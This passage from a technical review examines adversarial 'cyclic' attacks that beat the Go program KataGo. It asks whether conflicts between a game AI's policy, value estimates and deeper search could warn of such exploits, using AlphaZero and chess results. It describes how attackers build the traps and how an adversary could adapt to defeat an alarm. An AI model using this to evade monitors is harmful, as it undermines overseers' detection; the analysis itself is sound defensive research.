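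The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it tends to win or lose by a huge margin. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, shows eight sample games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It otherwise plays Go poorly, and a public version that played over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank.

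On the forum LessWrong, Wu suggests why KataGo misjudges these groups. Its network is convolutional, so in each layer a point receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty.

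Wu is more than 70% confident that this is broadly what happens. His best evidence is that the error usually disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. He also estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common and don't cause the error.

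If he is right, the attack positions are both unfamiliar and exploitable, yet the network's outputs would not conflict. The policy prior and the value estimate come from two small output sections attached to the same network body. If that body counts too many liberties, both outputs use the wrong count, so the value estimate treats the ring as safe and the prior gives little weight to moves that would defend it.

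### Win rates against deeper search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unprotected | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unprotected | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69–91% and 58–84%. Still, KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary was trained against victims that used at most 131,072 visits.

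The adversary's win rate falls as the victim searches more, which suggests that search sometimes overrides the network's misjudgement. Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons. The adversary predicts its victim's moves from the prior alone, and these predictions get worse with more victim search. A victim with much more search also plays differently from those the adversary trained against. Finally, a deeper search might make the victim build fewer rings without evaluating them any better.

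They also examined ten games that the adversary lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let the victim escape. In the other six, the victim broke out or connected to another group. These moves could have been a response to the danger, but they were also typical of a player tidying up a won game. So a win for the victim is not good evidence that its search disagreed with its network.

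### Lead time

An alarm has a lead time of zero if it sounds while the agent is choosing the last move that could still save the game. That is early enough as long as the agent can still change its move. A negative lead time means the alarm came too late.

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows one game. The victim, playing Black with 1,600 visits, estimates its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. The adversary starts the small inner group at move 20 and begins to surround the ring at move 74, which takes more than 100 moves. The last chance to save the ring comes at move 189. The page calls this the adversary's move, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves, and the page also says that the victim could have played elsewhere "on 189". The game continues for another 109 moves, though the victim's position is hopeless.

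An alarm would therefore have had to sound by move 189, but the value estimate usually swings too late for that. Wang and colleagues report that the victim's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In two samples of games described below, the last saving move came on average 6.36 and 8.36 moves before the capture. If the estimate collapsed one move before the capture in those games too, an alarm triggered by the swing would have sounded about 5 or 7 moves too late on average.

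Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. In one of these games, the program's ring was beyond rescue by move 189, though it still had several liberties. The program resigned at move 237, after losing the ring.

Some games do contain earlier swings. In one randomly selected game, a victim with 4,096 visits gave itself these chances of winning:

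| Move | Victim's estimate |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273. An alarm for drops of more than 50 points would have sounded at move 250, 23 moves earlier. But *Game analysis* does not identify the last move that could have saved the ring, so the alarm might have come too late. The swings occurred during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone in the same place and must play elsewhere before recapturing. Ordinary ko fights can also decide games, so an alarm on swings would probably sound during some of those too.

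### Why value gaps appear late

Even a perfect search would not make the value gap a useful warning here. The victim is winning until the deciding move because it can still save the ring, so both the network and a perfect search would evaluate the position as a win. At the deciding move the position is still won, but the move the network rates highest gives up the win.

| | Before the deciding move | At the deciding move | After it |
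|---|---|---|---|
| Network's value estimate | Win | Win | Win |
| Value from a perfect search | Win | Win | Loss |
| Network's favourite move | Usually sound | Loses the game | Cannot save the game |

The values therefore conflict only after the victim has lost its last chance. Comparing preferred moves reveals the conflict one turn earlier, which is a lead time of zero. A real search might give a slightly earlier warning, because it averages in some of the losing lines it tries.

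If the network again gives nearly every move a 99% chance of winning, the softmax comparison would be as uninformative as in the pass attack. In that case, the remaining option would be to compare the move that the network or a shallow search prefers at the deciding move with the one a deeper search chooses.

### Deeper searches of the deciding positions

In Appendix H of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested how much search the victim needs to choose correctly at the deciding move. They used ten positions from games that a victim with 1,600 visits had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Pelrine picked the last position in each game from which the victim could still have won. He looked for positions with fairly clear good and bad moves, because Go players can often delay a decision with a threat that the opponent has to answer. The researchers then repeated the search with more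 visits and recorded whether its first choice was correct, losing or inconclusive (only postponing the outcome).

They also tested six positions in which the adversary could capture the ring three moves after the deciding move, to see whether such short traps could fool a deeper search.

| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: losing | Six short traps: correct |
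|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the one short trap that 500,000 visits did not solve, a million visits also failed, but 2.5 million found the right move.

An alarm could flag a position whenever a deeper search prefers a different move from the 1,600-visit search. All ten moves chosen at 1,600 visits were losing, so any correct or inconclusive choice by a deeper search must be a different move. The alarm would therefore have flagged at least 3 of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, 7 at 50,000, 8 at 100,000 and 250,000, and 9 at 500,000. The true numbers could be higher, because a deeper search can also switch from one losing move to another.

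This is the best evidence that a disagreement signal could catch cyclic attacks, but it has several weaknesses. The tables record which moves the search preferred, not how strongly. A change of first choice could mean that the search had found the capture and shifted nearly all its visits to another move, or that two moves were almost tied. A threshold on the KL divergence or the value gap would flag the first case and might miss the second. In one position, for example, the search's first choice was correct at 50,000 visits, inconclusive at 100,000 and correct again at 250,000.

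An expert selected the ten positions for clarity, and all of them came from games in which the shallower search had failed. They therefore cannot show how often a deeper search changes its preferred move in ordinary positions, where the change may be harmless. Catching nine of the ten also took over 300 times as many visits as the victim had used in the game.

The results were worse for positions from games against a stronger victim. Wang and colleagues took five random games that the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo playing with a million visits. In each game, they found the last position where a move could still have saved KataGo, and searched it with one billion visits, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. The search still chose a losing move in all five positions. An alarm triggered by the search changing from a losing move to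 a correct one would therefore have missed them all.

### Why the search stays silent

One possible reason is that the search never tries the saving move. Suppose an idealised AlphaZero has a favourite move with an average value of 0.98 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is a 99% chance of winning. The saving move has a prior of 0.001, the exploration constant c is 1.5, and the search values untried moves at 0. It then tries the saving move only when

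1.5 × 0.001 × √N > 0.98 + 1.5 × 0.999 × √N / (1 + N).

The last term is the favourite's exploration bonus, which is tiny by this stage. √N has to reach about 655, so the first visit comes after about 430,000 visits to the favourite. This delay falls to about 4,500 visits for a prior of 0.01 and rises to about 43 million for a prior of 0.0001.

KataGo instead values an untried move slightly below the current position's average, with a penalty that grows with the share of the prior that the search has already tried. In a position that looks 99% won, an untried move therefore starts close to 0.98 instead of at 0. Tseng and colleagues list a maximum penalty of 0.1 at the root in their victims' configuration. With that setting, the search first tries the move after about 6,300 visits. A search of a billion visits would miss the move entirely only if its prior were about two in a million. A low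 prior on the saving move could therefore explain failures at 1,600 visits, but it probably doesn't explain the failures at a billion.

The larger problem is that visiting the saving move gives the search little information, because the network estimates a 99% chance of winning after either that move or the favourite. The search would have to find that the favourite loses by following the adversary's attack until the capture is close enough for the network to evaluate it correctly.

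The adversary's moves in this sequence are likely to have low priors, because the network treats an attack on the ring as pointless. Suppose the capture comes five moves after the deciding move, so the adversary plays three of them, and the network gives each a prior of 2%. As long as the value estimates are all the same, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. About eight in a million (0.02³) of the visits to the favourite move then follow the full attack. A search with 1,600 visits would almost certainly miss it, while one with 500,000 would reach it about four times. If the capture comes seven moves after the deciding move, the adversary needs a fourth move, and the search needs 50 times as many visits to reach the capture as often.

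The policy divergence and the value gap therefore both stay near zero until the search reaches the capture, however many visits it has used. After that, the search can select the attack on the adversary's turns, and its result may change quickly. This fits the sudden changes in the victim's estimates, but the calculation is only a simplified model, and nobody has published the visit counts from these searches.

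The short traps suggest that length is not the only factor. When three moves separate the deciding move from the capture, the adversary plays only two moves, yet a search with 100,000 visits still failed in four of the six positions. For the search to fail in the simplified model, the product of the two priors would have to be below about one in 100,000, for example 0.3% each.

### Longer traps for deeper searches

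The adversary also adapts to the victim's search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 randomly chosen wins by an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against victims with up to 256 visits, with 25 wins by the fully trained version. In these games, the earlier version's victims had 1,600 visits and the fully trained version's had ten million. For each game, Pelrine counted the moves from the last move that could have prevented the capture to the capture itself.

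| | Earlier adversary | Fully trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's visits in these games | 1,600 | 10 million |
| Average moves to capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Games with a three-move trap | 6 | 0 |

The difference in the averages is statistically significant (p = 0.0143). Two extra moves usually mean one more by each player. In the example above, one more adversary move with a prior of 2% would make the attack 50 times harder to find.

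Part of the difference could be a selection effect. A victim with ten million visits avoids short traps, so it would lose mostly to long ones even if the adversary had not changed its play. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, because the adversary won most of its games at that visit count. They also saw the adversary's traps grow longer during training. Until nearly 500 million training steps, the adversary had trouble beating victims with 4,096 visits, and many of its traps were fewer than three moves long. It then began to build rings that took longer to capture, and its win rate rose.

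An opponent could presumably adapt to an alarm in the same way. If KataGo normally used 4,096 visits and an alarm compared its move with the choice of a 100,000-visit search, an adversary trained against the combination would lose whenever the alarm worked. Training would therefore favor traps that the 100,000-visit search also misses. The five positions at one billion visits show that such traps exist even for searches far larger than is practical. Nobody has trained an adversary against an alarm, so it is unclear how much harder the alarm would make it to build these traps.

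### Retrained KataGo networks

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He reported that the policy and value predictions changed dramatically in many of these positions within two months, and took this as further evidence that such rings had been very rare in ordinary self-play.

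The original adversary soon became almost harmless. Against the network of May 2023, it won 5.9% of 2,000 games when the victim didn't search, and none of 400 games when the victim used 1,600 visits. But each time KataGo improved, further training of the adversary produced a new form of the attack:

| KataGo network | Training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
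|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each row shows a different adversary, so the increase from 47% to 75% does not mean KataGo got worse. The adversary in the last row also wins 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The new attacks use rings of different shapes. The attack on the May 2024 network builds a larger, oblong ring, and the attack on the December 2023 network puts nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the retraining left fewer kinds of ring that work.

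A more thorough defence trained a victim and an adversary in turns against each other for nine rounds. The final victim usually beat the adversaries it had already met, but the final adversary, which trained against that victim, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also made the victim weaker in general. The final victim lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it had started from.

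Retraining may make a comparison between shallow and deep search more useful. Against the 2022 network, the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% when the victim searched over 2,000 times as much. Against the December 2023 network, it fell from 65% to 27% with 16 times as much search. A separate adversary trained against the final victim of the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. A partly corrected network may misjudge the ring in the current position but evaluate it correctly a few moves later, so the search result would differ from the network's initial evaluation. This is an inference from win rates, and the earlier alternative explanations also apply here.

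The May 2024 network is the newest one tested. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because that would have taken extra engineering work. The results therefore do not show whether KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks are still vulnerable.

### Comparing different programs

If KataGo's policy, value and search all make the same mistake, an alarm could compare KataGo's evaluation with another program's. Wu tried several positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other developers had trained separately. He reports that their policy and value predictions were just as badly wrong as KataGo's. An alarm based on disagreement between these programs would probably not have gone off in these positions.

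Actual games support this. Without any further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a novice-level player should win no games against such programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero without computer assistance when the program was searching with 100,000 visits.

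Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every point can exchange information directly with every other point, but it was also vulnerable. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. After further training, an adversary used a cyclic attack to beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Wu's explanation depends on information passing only between neighbouring points, so it cannot fully explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side challenges.

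A network that has trained on the attack would provide a better second value estimate to compare with the victim's. The adversary's estimate is less confident than the victim's and changes much more slowly during a game, so the two clearly conflict for much of it. A retrained KataGo network might also disagree with the 2022 version. But both networks are useful for this comparison only because someone had already found the attack, and the new forms of the attack suggest that they could miss a ring of a different shape.

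### Signals inside the network

The rings can also be detected without a second judge. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, by moving one stone or changing the colour of one or two. The edits did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and they changed the score little or not at all, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. This consistency check is like the ones for chess positions and needs only two network evaluations. However, the tester has to know that rings are the problem to choose which stones to change.

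The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for the two versions of a position. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a retrained one on a single position with a ring. This suggests that these channels are connected to the error, though the error may begin in an earlier layer.

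This kind of signal could work where the others fail, because these channels can still indicate that the board contains a ring when the prior, the value estimate and a deep search all agree. It could also come early. In a game that Pelrine won against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he lured the program into completing the ring around move 95. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, when KataGo could still have defended, and KataGo resigned at move 210. An alarm that responded to the ring itself could have given at least 27 moves of warning.

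The channels seem to respond to rings in general, including safe ones. The difference between the two versions was fainter but still clearly visible when the ring was safe, and it disappeared when both versions had a broken ring. An alarm based on these channels would therefore flag some harmless positions, though perhaps not often if large rings really occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wang and colleagues examined only a handful of edited positions and did not measure how the channels behave in ordinary games, so the false-alarm rate is not yet known. They also found the channels by comparing positions with and without a ring, which they could do only because the adversary had already revealed the weakness.

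## AlphaZero on solved games

The Go experiments had to rely on deeper searches and human experts to identify errors. In smaller games that have been solved, a computer can calculate the result of perfect play and check the agent's values against it. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three such games: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. They found large value errors in unfamiliar positions. They also measured how strongly the agent's choice of moves conflicted with its values, but this measure would make a poor warning because it can be high when the agent has made no mistake.

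### How the measure works

The measure is the softmax comparison introduced earlier. It turns the network's values one move ahead, taken from the point of view of the player choosing the move, into move probabilities q:

q(a) = exp(v(s′ₐ)) / Σ exp(v(s′_b)),

where s′ₐ is the position after move a and the sum runs over all legal moves b. Policy-value misalignment is then KL(π ‖ q), the KL divergence of the agent's policy π from q.

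Grupen and colleagues are inconsistent about which policy their misalignment measure uses. They introduce misalignment as a contradiction inside the network, between the prior p and the value estimate v, and describe the measure as a way to evaluate any trained network. But the π in their formula is the search policy, which comes from the visit counts. The formula therefore compares the search result with the network's values one move ahead, and the prior affects it only by steering the search. A high score could mean that the search has corrected a prior that agreed with the values.

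The formula doesn't include v(s), the value of the current position, so the divergence doesn't change if the network wrongly values that position as lost but values every position after it correctly. The softmax also depends only on the differences between values, so a network that rates every move 0.5 too high gets the same divergence as an accurate one.

### Value errors behind optimal play

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for Grupen and colleagues to check every legal position. With 25 visits per move, AlphaZero quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent, but its value estimates were much less reliable. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true value, so it ranges from 0 to 4. An error above 1 occurs only when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the closer it is to 4, the more confident that prediction is. The results imply that about 4% of all positions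 had an error above 3. The errors were largest in rarely visited positions.

An agent can get optimal results against a perfect opponent without playing optimally everywhere, because those games reach only a small part of the game tree. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares standard AlphaZero with exact solutions of the small board games Connect Four and Chomp, and finds that AlphaZero's moves are far from consistently optimal, even with search.

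Search also hides weaknesses in the prior. In his doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse when the tic-tac-toe matches were repeated without search. The agent sampled its moves from the prior instead of always taking the most likely one, so it sometimes played moves to which the prior gave a low probability. This may explain part of the drop.

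*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) ranked Connect Four positions by how often they occurred in the agents' games and used an exact solver to find their true values. Here too, the average value error rose steadily as positions became rarer, although the solver needed less and less time for them. Rare positions tend to come late in the game, when few continuations remain, so they are easy to search but hard for the network to evaluate. Search should therefore often contradict the value estimate in these positions.

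Errors can also occur in states that are common in training. In Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other, Neumann and Gros found that the largest agent's estimates for early positions, including some of the most common in its games, first improved and then got worse as training continued. They suggest that the network forgot what it had learned about these positions while fitting large numbers of positions from the end of the game. A record of how often training visited each state would not reveal this kind of error.

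### Forcing the least likely move

The 4×4 game and Connect Four have too many positions to check exhaustively, so Grupen and colleagues looked for positions with large value errors. They had a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times at each game. After every search, they forced it to play the move with the lowest probability instead of the highest, which led it into positions that ordinary training would have rarely covered. They then collected the distinct endgame positions where the value error was above 1.

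| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions collected | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average value error | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Average divergence | 1.41 nats | 0.975 nats |

An error of 2.63 corresponds to valuing a won position at about −0.6. Three separately trained models misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors are not limited to one training run.

No opponent was trying to exploit the agent in these positions, which Grupen and colleagues call adversarial. AlphaZero reached them only because the researchers made it play moves it would have rejected. The positions are good examples of out-of-distribution states, but there is little reason to think they are exploit-prone. In an endgame, even a short search reaches finished games and their true results, so the agent may well play correctly despite its value estimate. To test this, the researchers would have needed an opponent to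 play on from these positions against the agent with its search switched on.

The average divergences are also hard to interpret, because Grupen and colleagues report them for positions selected for their large value errors but give no corresponding average for endgame positions that the network valued correctly. An agent that puts all its probability on one of four equally good moves has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is almost the same as the 4×4 average.

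We can't tell from an average how many errors an alarm would catch. An alarm with a threshold of 1 nat would flag all the 4×4 positions if each had a divergence near 1.41, but it would miss half of them if half were at 2.82 and the rest at zero. The paper reports neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates, though both would be easy to calculate for tic-tac-toe because the researchers already had the network's values and the true result for every position.

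### Conflict without novelty

The conflict persisted in an agent that had seen every position, which suggests that unfamiliarity did not cause it. Grupen and colleagues trained this agent on tic-tac-toe by starting each self-play game from a random legal position, so that it visited all positions many times. Its value estimates had essentially no errors above 3, yet its average divergence was higher than that of ordinary AlphaZero. Their remedy, described at the end of this section, had a divergence about 50% below AlphaZero's and more than 60% below the random-start agent's, so the random-start agent's divergence must have been roughly a quarter above AlphaZero's.

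The agent with the most accurate values also had the most conflict between policy and values, in positions that were all familiar to it. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The divergence formula may explain at least part of this result more simply. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect value network gives them equal values. If the search policy always opens in the centre, the divergence is ln 9, or 2.20 nats, even though neither the policy nor the values are wrong. Better value estimates can increase the divergence by removing small errors that happened to favour the policy's choice.

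Random starting positions become impractical in larger games, but training can cover a wider range of positions without them. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, kept an archive of positions visited in earlier games or examined during search, and started many self-play games from these. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, their agent learned from fewer games than standard AlphaZero and beat it head to head. They did not measure policy-value misalignment. The tic-tac-toe result suggests that such training would improve the value estimates without necessarily reducing the misalignment.

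### Conflict without error

The divergence provides little information about errors. For example, suppose a position has seven legal moves, as in Connect Four. The policy chooses one move with certainty, and the network values each move at either +1 (a win) or −1 (a loss).

| Move played | Network's values | Values correct? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only winning move | Played move +1, other six −1 | Yes | 0.59 nats |
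| A losing move | Played move +1, other six −1 | No | 0.59 nats |
| One of seven winning moves | All seven +1 | Yes | 1.95 nats |
| The only winning move | All seven −1 | No | 1.95 nats |
| The only winning move | One other move +1, played move and the rest −1 | No | 2.59 nats |

In the first row, the softmax gives the winning move a share of e / (e + 6/e), or 55%, and the negative log of that share is 0.59 nats. An agent whose policy and values share a blind spot gets the same 0.59 nats.

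When all seven moves win, the divergence is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, whichever move the policy picks. It is also 1.95 nats when the network wrongly rates all seven moves as losses even though the played move wins. An alarm with a threshold between 0.59 and 1.95 nats would flag both the harmless position and the serious error, but would miss the shared blind spot.

Positions with many equally good moves are common once a game is decided. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) examines AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one position, AlphaZero could have won at once but played a move that delayed the win. The network gave every available move a value above 0.99, so the quick win and the slower ones had nearly the same value.

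In such positions the divergence grows with the number of legal moves, so a fixed threshold would behave differently as the board fills up. Dividing by ln n, where n is the number of legal moves, would put positions on a common scale, but the harmless seven-move position would still get the highest score possible with equal values.

A better measure might be the value of the agent's best-rated move minus the value of the move it plays, both by its own estimates. This difference is 2 when the network rates the played move as a loss and another as a win. It is zero when seven equally winning moves are available, so it avoids the false conflict. But it is also zero when the network rates all the moves as losses, so it misses one kind of error that the divergence registers.

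### A one-move comparison in chess

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) offer some evidence for comparing moves in this way. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela Chess Zero's intermediate layers had favoured the correct move but its final policy chose another. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the policy usually chose a quieter move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the policy's move. Checking whether the policy's move had a value at all lower than another move's would have flagged nearly all of these errors without a search.

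Comparing the policy with the value of the puzzle position itself would have been much less useful. The network's estimates for that position averaged only a 21.6% chance of a win and a 42.1% chance of a draw. After the correct move, the average win chance rose to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value estimate accounts for the policy's own mistakes, so if the policy is unlikely to choose the winning move, the value doesn't indicate a winning position either.

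The puzzles also show why it matters whether a measure uses the prior or the search policy. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that Leela uses in training, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The search then matched the network's values one move ahead, and both differed from the prior. A divergence calculated from the search policy, as in Grupen and colleagues' formula, would therefore tend to be lower than one calculated from the prior, even though the prior was wrong.

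Comparing the search with the prior does reveal the conflict. Sandmann and colleagues report the cross-entropy between them, which is the KL divergence KL(π ‖ p) plus a term for how widely the search spreads its visits. It averaged 2.22 nats on these puzzles and 0.52 on 23,601 puzzles that the policy solved. The difference is large, but much of it follows from how they chose the sets, since the first contains only puzzles that the policy got wrong.

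The 97.0% also depends on how the puzzles were selected. Every puzzle had a clearly winning line, and Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the network confidently found the later moves once the first had been played. Positions that the network misjudges throughout were therefore much less likely to qualify. They also don't report how often the values and policy favour different moves in ordinary games, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. An alarm may not be needed for these puzzles, because a longer search usually finds the correct first move. Leela played it in 54% of them with a search of eight positions, 92% with 128, and 99% with 2,048.

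### Training policy and values to agree

Grupen and colleagues treat misalignment as a fault to correct, and their remedy, VISA-VIS, has two parts. One, Value-Informed Selection (VIS), changes how the agent chooses moves in self-play. The agent samples some moves from the search policy, as usual, and others from q, the probabilities derived from the values. Since either may be used at any move, training should push the search policy and q towards each other.

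Value-Informed Symmetric Augmentation (VISA) uses only the network's values. For each training position, it creates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions, then adds the one whose value differs most from the original's to the training data. VISA is meant to remove errors that cause this kind of inconsistency, which Fluri and colleagues used to find errors in Leela.

On the positions they had collected by forcing unlikely moves, Grupen and colleagues compared the two agents:

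| | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 divergence | 1.41 nats | 0.327 nats | 76% |
| 4×4 value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Connect Four divergence | 0.975 nats | 0.425 nats | 56% |
| Connect Four value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |

Training the policy and values to agree could make their disagreement more or less useful as a warning. It might correct their errors, leaving fewer to detect, or it might teach them to make the same errors, which disagreement would no longer reveal. Lower divergence is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires looking at the value errors. These fell substantially in both games, which partly supports the first explanation.

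The errors fell less than the divergence did, and their averages of 1.20 and 1.29 are still above 1, the level that indicates a wrong winner. Because no error can exceed 4, an average of 1.20 means that at least 7% of the positions still have an error above 1. For Connect Four, with an average of 1.29, the minimum is about 10%. The true shares could be much larger. This agent's average divergence is far lower than AlphaZero's, so a threshold chosen for AlphaZero would probably miss more of the remaining errors.

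This comparison also has a selection effect. Grupen and colleagues chose the positions because AlphaZero had misjudged them, so almost any other agent would look better on them. This is less of a concern for the 4×4 positions, which three separate AlphaZero models had misjudged, but VISA-VIS could still misjudge other positions, and a fair test would repeat the forced-move search on it. The tic-tac-toe results are the best evidence that the remedy removes real errors, because they cover every legal position and so avoid the selection effect. There VISA-VIS reduced the share of positions with an error above 3 from about 4% to 0.6%, and the average error on positions outside its training experience from 1.44 to 0.64.

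It is less clear that agreement removed the large value errors. VIS alone also improved the value estimates, but it makes the agent play more varied games too. With one winning move and six losing ones, sampling from q plays a losing move 45% of the time even if the values are perfect, so the agent visits many positions that ordinary self-play would avoid. Visiting more positions nearly eliminated the random-start agent's large value errors, while its divergence stayed high. VIS may have improved the values in the same way and lowered the divergence through a separate effect.

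That separate route could even make the policy worse. If the policy learned an equal mixture of always playing the winning move and the softmax, it would play the winning move in the seven-move example only 78% of the time, but its divergence from the softmax would fall from 0.59 to 0.11 nats. Grupen's thesis provides some evidence against this, at least in tic-tac-toe, where the VISA-VIS policy without search played much better than AlphaZero's, though still not perfectly.

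Grupen also asks whether removing misalignment could suppress good moves along with bad ones. His example is Move 37, an unexpected and celebrated move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He leaves the question open. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are probably too small to test it, because a modest search can find most of the good moves the policy overlooks.

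## Video-game agents that compare value estimates at several depths

Grupen and colleagues compared AlphaZero's choice of moves with its values one move ahead. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) compared value estimates at several depths. They proposed that differences between these estimates indicate that the agent has not learned enough about its current state. This is probably the most direct published proposal for detecting out-of-distribution states through disagreement. They tested it on agents that play video games and control simulated robots. Such an agent usually doesn't know the rules of its environment, so it may learn a model that predicts the reward and next state after an action.

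### Estimates at different depths

The value of a state is the total reward the agent expects to collect from there on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ slightly below 1. The agent's value function v̂ estimates this total directly. The agent can also use its model to imagine k steps of its own play, add up the predicted rewards, and apply the value function to the state it expects to reach:

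v̂ₖ(s) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₖ + γᵏ·v̂(sₖ).

With k = 0, this is the direct estimate. As k grows, the estimate depends more on the model and less on the value function. Self-inconsistency is the standard deviation of the estimates across several values of k.

A more common way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and see where their predictions differ. Each added network requires more weights, whereas self-inconsistency needs only one model and one value function, which many agents already have.

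If both are exact, the estimates must agree. The true value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

v(s) = E[r₁ + γ·v(s₁)].

This is the Bellman equation. Applying it again to s₁ gives v(s) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·v(s₂)], and repeating the substitution k times gives the expected value of the formula for v̂ₖ. Every depth then returns v(s), so the standard deviation across depths is zero. If the expected estimates differ, the model or the value function must be wrong somewhere along the imagined path.

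The reverse does not hold. Agreement shows that the value function fits the model's predictions, but those predictions may be false. Suppose an agent is three steps from an exit that pays 10 points, and γ is 0.9. The true values are 8.1 for the current state, 9 for the next and 10 for the one after that. The table compares three versions of this situation:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Standard deviation | True value |
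|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and value function are exact | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Value function rates the next two states at 7 and 4 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Exit is locked, but model and value function both expect 10 points | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm with a threshold of 1 point would flag only the second version. There the direct estimate is correct and the deepest estimate is the least accurate, so an agent that responded by trusting its look-ahead would replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. The estimates at every depth miss the locked exit, so they are identical to those of an agent whose estimates are all correct.

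Some training methods make this kind of error more likely. Dreamer, one of the agents that Filos and colleagues used, learns its value function entirely from its model's predictions, which makes the two consistent. If the model predicts a reward that doesn't exist, the value function will learn to include that reward too.

A Go program is given the rules, so it always predicts the board after a move correctly. Agreement between its value estimates at different depths therefore shows only that the estimate stays the same over a few simulated moves, as it does during most of a cyclic attack.

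### A withheld cell and unseen game levels

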